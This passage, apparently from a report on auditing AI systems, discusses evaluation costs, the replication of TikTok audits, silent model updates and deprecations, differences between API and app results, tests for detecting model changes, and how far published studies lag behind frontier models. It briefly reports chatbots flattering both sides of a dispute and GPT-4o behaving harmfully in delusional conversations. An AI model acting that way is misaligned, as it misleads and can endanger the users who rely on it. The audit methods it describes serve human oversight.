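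Running each task several times is expensive for auditors but hard to avoid, because a single run can't show how consistently an agent succeeds. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate could fall from 60 per cent on a single attempt to 25 per cent when it had to succeed eight times in a row.

Researchers have found ways to save money on testing, but these help least with agents, which cost the most to test. For question-and-answer benchmarks, a much smaller set of questions can cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best comparable method achieves a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction. Shi and colleagues stop a run early once its outcome looks clear, which eliminates 13 to 26 per cent of the steps. Their method learns from earlier agents' attempts at the same tasks, so it offers little to an auditor with a new test.

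Prices for a given level of ability fall over time. In robot tasks described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached 91 per cent success at an estimated $60 per task, while the later Sonnet 5.5 reached almost 99 per cent for $12. But auditors usually want to test the latest models on harder tasks. A separate test of six frontier models in 1,800 simulated robot episodes took about 99,000 calls and cost $4,936. Published budgets may also leave out failed and abandoned runs.

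These sums are trivial for an AI company, but a single GAIA run on an expensive model can exceed a graduate student's annual travel budget. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that such costs have made independent benchmarking unaffordable for many academics and encouraged private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only some of their data. Academics can ask AI companies for free credits. Researchers who audit agents need this help most, so they could end up with more ties to the companies than those who test chatbots for bias.

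### Careers

The pressure to publish quickly encourages researchers to study systems that are easy to query. A researcher can test a popular chatbot in an afternoon, while an application for a platform's internal data can take months and end in refusal. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators concentrate on well-known models, but this may be because those models affect the most people.

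There is evidence that fast-moving research is often careless. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) examined 2,054 papers about language models, nearly half from the first six months of 2024. Fifty-seven per cent claimed to beat all earlier results, and only about a quarter of those included a statistical test. The share with tests fell between 2023 and 2024. De Wynter, who works at Microsoft and the University of York, blames pressure to keep up, overloaded peer review, and models that make papers quick to produce.

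The explanation for the shortage of statistical tests is an opinion, although the shortage itself was measured. GPT-4o labelled the papers, with an average accuracy of about 92 per cent when checked against human labels. The papers were among the most cited in the field and probably few were audits, so the figures describe the research culture auditors work in rather than their audits.

Another common argument is that a dramatic finding helps a career more than a reassuring one. If so, the published record will exaggerate how often AI systems misbehave. De Wynter found no detectable difference in citations between papers that reported negative results and those that did not, and none for papers that tested languages other than English. That is mild evidence against a penalty for such work. But citation counts would miss any null results that researchers never wrote up because they expected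 nobody to be interested.

Pressure to publish new findings probably harms long-running audits most. Asking a chatbot the same salary questions every month for three years costs little in API fees, but somebody has to maintain the test, and the thirtieth round may produce nothing new enough to publish. A doctoral student could use the same time to write several papers about different models. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet.

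People repeat expensive tests, but they get little credit for it and often leave nothing others can use. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a company, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying for overlapping runs, then publishing a single score without the underlying answers. It proposes a shared format for complete results, which would save money but would not give young researchers any more reason to repeat tests.

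The job market may also influence what is studied. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. A student who hopes to work at OpenAI might hesitate to embarrass it, or might decide that finding a serious fault is the best way to get noticed. Nobody has established which reaction is more common. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing what researchers publish before and after they join a company, which would help separate the effect of the job from the company's choice of whom to hire.

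## Can an audit be repeated, and does its finding last?

Academics get little credit for repeating an audit, and it can take a lot of work. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) report spending about nine person-months repeating earlier audits of a single platform. Many of the findings had changed, and they could not always tell why.

### The TikTok audits, three and a half years on

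The team mainly repeated two studies of how TikTok personalises its "For You" feed, published by Boeker and Urman in 2022 and by Vombatkere and colleagues in 2024. Both studies used sock-puppet accounts and found that following a creator changed the feed most, and that watching a video had about as much influence as liking it.

Mosnar and colleagues created new accounts in pairs and ran each pair at the same time. The control account scrolled through the feed in a fixed way. The personalised account did the same with one difference, such as liking videos about chosen subjects, watching them for longer, or connecting from another country. A session covered 250 videos, and a pair normally completed four sessions about a day apart. They repeated some tests with fresh accounts and got similar results, so the findings were probably not just due to chance.

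The team spent much of the nine months rebuilding the method. The code from the 2022 study lacked essential parts, and the link to the code from the 2024 study no longer worked. The 2022 accounts had looked for videos about a sports event held that year, which TikTok was unlikely to recommend in 2025. Advertisements now made up about a quarter of the feed and livestreams a twentieth, far more than before. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the work. It also banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team dropped the country from the audit.

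The new data, from January and February 2025, contradicted the older studies on several points. Watching now appeared to influence the feed more than following did. The earlier researchers had found little extra effect from watching more than 75 per cent of a video, but in 2025 watching a video four times had a strong effect. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were only 10 per cent similar, compared with 35 per cent in the 2022 study. One older result held up, as about 36 per cent of the videos matched the interests the researchers had given an account, within the 30 to 50 per cent that Vombatkere and colleagues had reported.

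After the audit, the team used EU data protection law to request TikTok's records of the accounts. The viewing history was almost exactly right, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gap, while likes and follows made in the phone app were recorded. TikTok's recommendation system may therefore not have used many of the likes and follows in the experiment. If so, an account that "followed" ten creators was little different from its control, and the finding that watching now matters more than following could be an artefact. The result about viewing time is more secure, because TikTok did record what the accounts watched.

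The choice of metric also changed the conclusions. The strict measure of similarity was the share of hashtags that two videos had in common. The lenient measure counted two videos as fully alike if a single hashtag matched, even partly. If two videos have ten hashtags between them and share two, they are 20 per cent similar on the strict measure and 100 per cent similar on the lenient one. On the strict measure, changing an account's country had a very large effect. The American control accounts were 25 to 38 per cent similar to each other, and most comparisons involving accounts in other countries gave figures about a tenth as high. On the lenient measure the difference was much smaller, with roughly 65 per cent for comparisons involving other countries and 80 to 90 per cent for the controls.

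A third measure was how far the feed moved from popular videos towards niche ones. The average popularity of recommended videos fell by 70 per cent for accounts that watched videos on chosen subjects for longer, and by 64 per cent for their controls. A researcher who looked only at popularity might have concluded that watching time had little effect.

### Four reasons a repetition can fail

If a repeated audit gives a different result, the system may have changed, the content on it may have changed, the method may be fragile, or the original finding may have been wrong. Each explanation requires different evidence.

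| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What is known about TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| The system changed | Old and new versions give different results when tested with the same content, or the company's records show a relevant change | Outsiders cannot run the old version |
| The content changed | The difference disappears when researchers compare similar videos from both periods | This requires the videos the original accounts saw, which auditors often do not release |
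| The method is fragile | A small change in the metric, topic or timing reverses the result while the system stays the same | The choice of metric changed several conclusions |
| The original was wrong | Rerunning the original analysis on the original data reveals an error | At least one earlier design had accounts watch relevant videos for a smaller share of their length than irrelevant ones |

Fragility is the best place to start, because auditors can test for it with data they already have. If a conclusion reverses when they switch between reasonable metrics, the choice of metric could explain why a later team disagreed, even without a change at TikTok. The system and the content had almost certainly changed too, but nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. Mosnar and colleagues recommend continuous audits, which would at least narrow down when a change occurred.

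### Random answers and silent updates

Changing content is less of a problem in audits of language models, because the auditor can send exactly the same words a year later. The main exception is a model that searches the web. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 the same health questions several times within a few weeks. On average, two answers to the same question shared only about 39 per cent of their cited websites.

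Chance can make a repeated audit of an unchanged model look like a failed replication. Suppose an audit with 1,570 queries per group finds a gap of 5 percentage points between applicants with White and Black names, and a repetition of the same size finds a gap of 1 point. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.5. Two audits of an unchanged model could therefore easily differ by 4 points. The right test is whether the two results differ significantly from each other. A significant result followed by a non-significant one does not by itself show that the model has improved.

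Auditors cannot remove all of this randomness. Even at a temperature of zero, a model's answers can vary with the number of requests the server is processing at once. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that includes a temperature setting, and earlier versions rejected non-default values for the newer Claude models. An auditor who used a temperature of zero on an older Claude model therefore cannot use the same setting on its successors.

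A model snapshot, which is a fixed and dated version, protects against only some changes. The weights may stay the same while the company alters the hidden instructions, the hardware or the software that runs the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites cases at two companies in 2025. In three incidents, altered instructions reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok through rogue employees or faulty updates. At Anthropic, infrastructure bugs that went undetected for weeks made Claude's answers worse, and at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

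Other model names don't refer to a fixed version. Researchers reach the model behind ChatGPT's "GPT-5.3 Instant" through an API name that ends in "latest", and OpenAI updated that model in March 2026 without changing its name. A paper that gives only such a name doesn't identify which version was tested.

### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

In the best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions and found large differences. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable, and some suspected OpenAI of weakening it to save money.

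Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* soon rebutted the study. In the study's first version, the mathematics test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. The critics added 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither checked the possible divisors. On a list of only primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores zero, although both are equally bad at mathematics.

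The coding test had a similar flaw. The researchers checked whether GPT-4's reply would run as a program exactly as written, but not whether the code was correct. The June version failed more often because it tended to surround its code with extra text. The model's behaviour had changed in both tests, but Normal Tech argued that there was no evidence it had lost any ability. The change would still have caused problems for a developer whose software relied on replies containing only code.

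The critique does not refute the later version of the study, which covers seven tasks instead of four. In that version, GPT-4's accuracy at telling primes from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent. If primes and non-primes were equally common, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent, so the March version of GPT-4 must have done more than repeat one answer. The critics had also chosen difficult non-primes, with no divisor below 30. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked, which is again a change in behaviour.

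Because OpenAI still offered both snapshots, the critics could test each with new questions and find the flaw within weeks. They could not have done so if OpenAI had already withdrawn the March version.

### When the model is withdrawn

On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop supporting Codex, its model for writing code, that Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, which was probably an underestimate. OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 as a substitute, but a researcher who got a different result with it could not tell whether the cause was the change of model or an error in the original paper. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using Codex for an unspecified period. At the time, it kept snapshots of its newer models for only three months.

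Notice periods are longer now. As of November 2026, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, and at least three months for specialised variants, including those behind ChatGPT. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and it may withdraw any model sooner for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for models it has released publicly, and has recently given little more than that.

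| Snapshot | Date of snapshot | Notice given | Shutdown | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (last version) | November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 26 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 15 months |

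OpenAI gave GPT-4o users three months' notice before shutting the model down, although it generally promises six for its main models. It does not explain the difference, but says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

Sixty days is enough time to rerun a prepared set of queries, but probably not enough for another team to read a new paper, obtain funding and repeat the study. The audit of salary advice by Born and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has promised to keep available until at least 17 February 2027, and Llama 3.3 70B, which can be tested for as long as somebody keeps a copy of its weights. Including a downloadable model in an audit therefore means that other teams can repeat part of it, though they may learn little about the commercial models from the result.

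Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access they need for continuing and comparative studies. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it undertook to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. An audit could therefore be repeated later, but researchers can't query weights in storage. The exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 but still runs. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still chat with the model and that anyone may apply for API access. Anthropic says it cannot afford to keep every model running, and it has not promised the same access to other models.

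At lower cost, auditors can run the old and new models side by side before the old one disappears. If they use the same questions and scoring on the same day and find a salary gap of $15,000 in one model and $2,000 in the other, the difference must come from the models or the way the company runs them. Once the old model is gone, auditors can only compare new answers with saved ones.

### The API is not the app

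An audit's finding about a company's API may also not hold for its chatbot, even on the same day. Most auditors test the API, although the public mostly uses the chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares the two by sending identical questions to the API and chatbot versions of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers turned off memory and other personal settings, started a new chat for each question, and sent each question to both versions within seconds so that no update could come between them.

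Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the app. Answers through the API were also slightly more consistent when the researchers repeated a question. For GPT-5.4, the difference in accuracy between the API and the app was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both were tested through the API.

Differences were much larger than the averages on some tests of the kind auditors use. In a test of flattery, the researchers gave a model both sides of a personal dispute and checked whether it agreed with each. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points better through the API than in the app, so an auditor who used only the API would have underestimated how often the app tells both people they are right. On a benchmark for social bias, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.3 through the API (92.8 against 91.5 per cent) but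 lower in the app (90.8 against 93.9 per cent).

The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the app. They added copies of the apps' hidden instructions that had circulated online, which made the API about as inconsistent as the app but barely affected the gap in accuracy. Changing the temperature and the amount of reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the app and the API ran exactly the same model, so part of the difference may come from different model versions.

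The difference between the app and the API can change direction from one model to the next, so auditors cannot apply a standard correction. In the health study, GPT-5.3 invited the user to continue the conversation in 98 per cent of its answers in the app and 71 per cent through the API, while GPT-5.4 did so in 67 per cent in the app and 99 per cent through the API. The medical content differed much less than the style, which is some reassurance for auditors who mainly care about the advice itself.

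Either the app or the API can behave worse, depending on the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how chatbots respond in disturbed or conspiratorial conversations. Harmful behaviour from GPT-4o was almost twice as intense through the API as in ChatGPT, and the app referred users to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and the app did worse. A finding from an API is therefore evidence about that API, and the auditor needs at least a sample of answers from the app before applying it to the app's users.

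### Checking whether the model is still the same

An auditor who suspects that an API has changed can compare its current answers with saved ones. The comparison has to be statistical because the answers vary even when the API hasn't changed. For example, an auditor might ask a model ten times in January to name a colour and get "blue" nine times and "green" once, then repeat the test in June and get "blue" three times and "green" seven times.

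A two-sample test asks whether answers from different months match less often than answers from the same month. Ten answers make 45 pairs. In January, 36 of the pairs match (0.80), and in June 24 do (0.53). Each January answer can also be paired with each June answer, and 34 of those 100 pairs match (0.34). The distance between the two samples is:

D = 0.80 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.65

If the model had not changed, D would be close to zero on average. To find out how often chance alone would produce a distance this large, the auditor pools the 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and calculates D again. The auditor repeats this many times and finds that D is 0.65 or more in only about 2 per cent of the splits, so the model, or something around it, has probably changed.

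Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, apply the same idea to longer answers by counting the positions at which two texts have the same word or character. They first tried it on models they had altered themselves. Some were quantised, meaning their weights had been rounded to save computing power, and others carried a hidden watermark in their text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically detected the change 77 per cent of the time.

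In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one company's API for one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could generate answers from the real models and compare them with each endpoint's. Eleven endpoints gave significantly different answers. The answers from one Perplexity endpoint differed from the real Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5's did. Auditing one endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this tie and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

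A failed identity test does not show what changed or whether it matters. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the test's distances with scores on a coding benchmark, larger distances only moderately predicted larger differences in accuracy. A provider could alter a model's style without affecting its treatment of women, or make a small change that widens a salary gap. The auditor still has to repeat the audit to find out whether its finding holds, and the identity test only helps to explain the result.

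Later methods are harder to evade or cheaper. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model on the auditor's own computer, so the auditor must have the weights. The queries look ordinary, so a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise the test and switch to the real model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses grey-box access. Its method could detect a single step of further training from the probabilities of one word, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier tests.

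A 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues detects changes to a model using only black-box access. At a temperature of zero, most prompts produce the same first word every time, but a few leave two words almost exactly tied, so the answer switches between them. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. The researchers send random short prompts three times each, keep those that produce more than one answer, and send them again later. If one of the two words has stopped appearing, the model has probably changed. In laboratory tests, hourly checks with this method would have cost about $2 a year, compared with $67 for a version of the test by Gao and her co-authors that was slightly less accurate.

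They monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. They confirmed one of these using Together AI's public change log. The company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a newer one twice the size. The endpoints were all cheap, so the results are weak evidence of how often leading models change. The method also depends on very low temperatures, so it would lose much of its sensitivity on the newer Claude models, which no longer let users set the temperature.

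Honest companies also change their settings, which can trigger a false alarm. *KBF* (2026) lists hidden instructions, sampling settings and serving software as legitimate reasons for a model's answers to shift. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a provider is sending some requests to a cheaper model. It looks for individual answers that are unusual for the original model, because a substitute model produces these, while different settings tend to shift all the answers a little.

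Model substitution is already a problem for academic research. Official APIs are expensive and unavailable in some countries, so some researchers buy access from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 of these resellers, found 187 academic papers that had used them, and reported deceptive claims by resellers about which models they supplied. If another team repeats one of those studies through the official API and gets a different result, the reason may be that the original study tested a different model from the one it named.

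## How far behind are the AI systems tested in published studies?

Researchers who publish tests of language models have usually tested a system well behind the best one available at the time, and the gap seems to be growing. The size of the gap is much less certain, because most of these researchers do not report when they ran their tests.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) made the largest attempt to measure this gap. They searched OpenAlex, the database that Bak-Coleman and colleagues used to trace industry ties, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and 18,574 papers met the criteria. A paper qualified if it tested at least one named model on a practical task, in a field such as medicine, law, coding or education, and reported a numerical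 result. Most such studies measure how well a model performs, for example on a medical exam. Audits are part of this wider literature, but nobody has measured the gap for audits of bias alone.

### Measuring the gap

Gringras and Salahshoor compared models of different ages and sizes using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines benchmark results in coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and multi-step tasks. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so success on a hard benchmark raises a model's score more than success on an easy one. The scale has no natural zero, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

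For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model tested from that of the best model publicly available on the test date. The most common gap was zero, found in the 17.2 per cent of papers that tested the best available model. The next most common was 12.63 points, the gap for papers that tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was the best model.

Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate a gap for 12,668 papers. The median was 10.45 points, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from 1.12 to 16.72. For scale, they compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), which are one major version and one product tier apart. The median gap is about 1.3 times the difference between their scores. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap is roughly ten months of progress.

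The gap grew by an estimated 4.07 points with each year of publication (95 per cent confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45), so the models in published studies were improving about two-thirds as fast as the best models. But the growth was uneven. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for those from 2024, and 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards. A trend measured from 2024 would therefore look much steeper than one measured from 2023.

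### How much depends on assumptions

Gringras and Salahshoor could check test dates only in papers with machine-readable full text. Of 4,757 such papers, 877 (18.4 per cent) gave a date. For all the others, they assumed that the researchers had run the tests 180 days before publication, or on the day the model came out if that was later. In papers that mentioned "ChatGPT" without a version, they counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. The table gives the median gap under these and other assumptions.

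| Assumption | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 10.45 |
| Undated tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Undated tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the test date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" means a likely model for the date of the test | 9.01 |
| "ChatGPT" means OpenAI's best model in the app at the time | 2.21 |
| No papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 |

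Every figure is above zero, but the largest is almost seven times the smallest.

The figure of 3.52 comes from the 746 papers with both a stated date and a model on the ECI scale. It requires no guesses about dates, but these papers are not typical, so it is not necessarily the true gap, and the other estimates are not necessarily exaggerated. Medical researchers gave the date in 28 per cent of papers, compared with 5 per cent for coding researchers. The readable full texts also came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the gap was smallest in 2024. Researchers careful enough to record a date may also be more likely to test a recent model. The difference between 3.52 and 10.45 therefore reflects different papers as well as different dates, and how much each contributes is unknown.

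The assumption about which model "ChatGPT" refers to almost certainly makes the gap look too large. It affects 1,897 papers in the main analysis. In 189 of them, the full text named the actual OpenAI model. The assumption had put the paper too far behind the best model in 119 of these cases, was harmless in 70, and never put it too close. Correcting those 189 papers did not change the median of 10.45, but they are only a tenth of the papers affected. Guessing the model from the date instead would make the gap look too small. Of 75 papers that ran their tests after GPT-4o came out and named an OpenAI model in the text, 46 had used an older model.

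Many teams tested several models, and Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap using each team's best one, which also makes the gap look smaller. If they had used the model furthest behind, the median gap would have been 14.01. They repeated the analysis with two other scales of ability and found a positive gap that grew over time on both.

Papers with negative conclusions about AI had gaps 0.29 points smaller on average than papers with positive ones, a difference well within the range of chance. The researchers had predicted larger gaps, which would have supported the common complaint that academics find AI disappointing because they test weak models. Journal articles alone fit the prediction, but preprints on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, showed a larger effect in the opposite direction. A reader therefore has no general reason to suspect that a critical study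 used an older model than a favourable one did.

### Is slow publishing to blame?

A study can fall behind because the journal took a long time to publish it, or because the researchers chose an old or cheap model. Faster peer review would fix only the first problem.

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined when the delay builds up. The study covered 1,845 publications that compared language models or tested them against a standard. At publication, the newest model in each had been out for a median of 474 days. For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili also found the date the journal received the manuscript. The newest model was already a median of 299 days old by then, and the journal took a median of 137 days to publish.

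Most of these articles came out after the developer had released a successor to the newest model they covered. In 80.6 per cent of those cases, the successor was already available when the journal received the manuscript, so even immediate publication would have meant that only about one in five of those articles appeared before the successor's release.

Journals may still account for part of the 299 days. The date of receipt is recorded by the journal that finally published the article, so the manuscript may already have spent months at other journals that rejected it. The 299 days also include the time researchers needed to get ethical approval, collect data and write. Gabashvili had no dates for any of these steps.

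*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. Iacono chose the studies to cover a wide range of subjects rather than at random, so these figures cannot be extended to the whole field. One person coded all the studies, with help from GPT-5.6 in finding them and checking dates.

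Even recent papers can cover old models. One article appeared three days after the journal accepted it, yet its newest model was already about 287 days old. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 covered models that were between 455 and 722 days old. A study of students' opinions about a chatbot built on GPT-4o did not test GPT-5 in the chatbot, although GPT-5 was used to polish the paper's prose.

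*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average age of the newest model named in a medical study rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. Some of that increase is automatic, because a model that is no longer updated gets a month older every month. If researchers had kept the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached almost 33 months. They did move to newer models, but only about half as fast as needed to stop the gap from growing.

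Randomised trials, which give the strongest evidence about patients, tested particularly old models. Their median lag was 21 months, compared with three months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the longer lag to the choice of model rather than the length of the trials. Sixty-two per cent of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other designs.

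The method can't separate the two explanations that cleanly. It dates each model family by its latest release before publication, so a trial that used an early GPT-4 would look up to date if OpenAI had released another GPT-4 while the trial was running. A team that began with GPT-3.5 when it was current, and published two years later, would appear to have chosen an obsolete model. The comparison among updated families also includes only 22 trials. Slow research could still explain much of the lag.

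The same delay also matters more than it used to. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) followed 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Each later year of release was associated with a 23 per cent shorter period of active use by scientists. A two-year study that would once have finished while other researchers were still using its model may now finish after they have stopped.

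### Cheaper models and missing settings

AI companies usually sell a family of models at different prices, so a researcher who tests a cheaper model can be behind even on the day it is released. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers whose best tested model had a stronger model from the same family, released within 90 days of it and available at the time of the test. The median shortfall was 12.63 points.

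This is the weakest of Gringras and Salahshoor's main results. They counted only papers that tested a model with a stronger sibling, so the shortfall had to be positive. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which their data placed exactly 90 days apart. When they moved GPT-4's release by one day to match OpenAI's date, the median fell to 8.54. Many of the GPT-3.5 papers also named the model only as "ChatGPT", and excluding every paper that did so removes about half of the 4,014. Some researchers surely save money by testing a cheaper model, and free credits could help them, but Gringras and Salahshoor had no information on why anyone chose a particular model.

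Even a paper that names the right model can leave readers unsure what the researchers tested. Many recent models can answer at once or reason at length first, and they often do better on hard problems when they reason. Of the 1,044 papers on models with this option, 23 (2.2 per cent) disclosed in the abstract whether it was on. The full text is a fairer test because abstracts are short, but the figure there was still only 21.2 per cent. Researchers described their prompts in 71.9 per cent of the full texts, and reported whether the model could use tools such as web search in 5.6 per cent of the papers where that applied. Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every setting that applied.

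When a study doesn't report the setting it used, readers can't check whether the test was fair, though the researchers may have used the strongest setting and forgotten to mention it. A missing date is just as much of a problem, because companies can update a model without changing its name. Better reporting is possible. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review by Ko and colleagues, which found that about half of 159 studies in leading medical journals gave the date of the test.

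### From one model to "AI"

A reader who knows which model a study tested, and with what settings, can take that into account. But many readers see only the abstract, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the models tested. The odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23 per cent with each year of publication.

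In one invented example, a team tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and concludes in its paper's abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. The team's measurements may be accurate, but a doctor who reads the story learns nothing about the model the hospital uses.

DeepSeek sorted the abstracts, and Gringras and Salahshoor corrected its count using 231 papers they had coded themselves. Relying on only one of the two coders would have given an estimate of 50.2 or 58.6 per cent, so "about half" is as precise as the evidence allows. They also counted every general conclusion equally, although a team that tests a dozen leading models from different companies has much better grounds for generalising about language models than a team that tests one cheap model.

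Far fewer papers had all four of the faults that Gringras and Salahshoor looked for: a gap of at least 12 points, weak or undisclosed settings, no comparison with human performance, and a conclusion about AI in general. In the fields where they expected a human comparison, 8.9 per cent of papers did.

### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. The first three items cover the exact model version, the provider and method of access, and the dates of the test. The next three cover which of the company's models the researchers chose and why, whether they claim to describe the best AI available or only a cheaper product, and what they compared the model with. Five more cover settings, including reasoning, tools and prompts. The last two cover how many times the researchers ran each question and whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

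The list would work for audits as well as performance tests. The item on access, for example, would show whether the researchers used the API or the chatbot, which can give different results.

Under the proposed checklist, journals would reject a paper without review if it didn't state the model version, the level of AI that the researchers claim to describe, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting all three would take about two sentences. The test date is not among them, although missing dates caused much of the uncertainty in *Frontier Lag*. In a separate specification of the same checklist, the grounds for rejection are instead a missing version or date, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two. Requiring the date seems the better choice, because a reader who has the version and the date can look up what else was on sale at the time and judge what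 level of AI the study describes.

A checklist does little unless editors enforce it. Since 2020, guidelines for medical trials of AI have required researchers to report the version of the system, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a language model also specified a version or similar detail. They searched only titles and abstracts, so some of the other trials may have given it in the full text. Even when enforced, a checklist can only help readers notice that a study is old.

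### Which findings expire with the model?

Researchers who test an older or cheaper model can reasonably answer that it may be the one people actually use. For *Evaluation of validity, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots for gestational diabetes*, for example, researchers chose chatbots that anyone could open on an official website and that many people already used for general questions. Auditors often have even more reason to test an older system, because an outdated one, such as the first version of Epic's sepsis model, can stay in use long after a better one is available.

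*Frontier Lag* does not answer this reply. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to measure the gap again against the best affordable model, but dropped the analysis because they did not have past prices for every model. The models in published studies could be much less than 10 points behind the models in common use. But the reply fails if researchers describe their result as a finding about AI, or if the company has already moved its ordinary users to a newer model.

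Whether the tested system's age matters depends on the claim. Iacono proposes sorting claims by how quickly a new model could overturn them, though nobody has yet tested the scheme.

| Type of claim | How long it is likely to last |
|---|---|
| What AI can or cannot do, and which model is best | Often only until the next major release |
| How a product behaves, such as what it refuses or costs | Until the company changes the product |
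| What kinds of mistakes models make | Varies, as a pattern can outlast a particular score |
| How people and institutions respond to AI | Often longer, but still partly dependent on the model |

Claims that AI cannot do something are the easiest to overturn, because one better model can refute them. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* reviews studies from 2023 to 2025 that tested whether chatbots agree with the specialist panels that plan cancer treatment. Early studies of GPT-3.5 found less agreement and more invented information than later studies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A conclusion from the early results that chatbots were useless for this work would have been out of date within two years.

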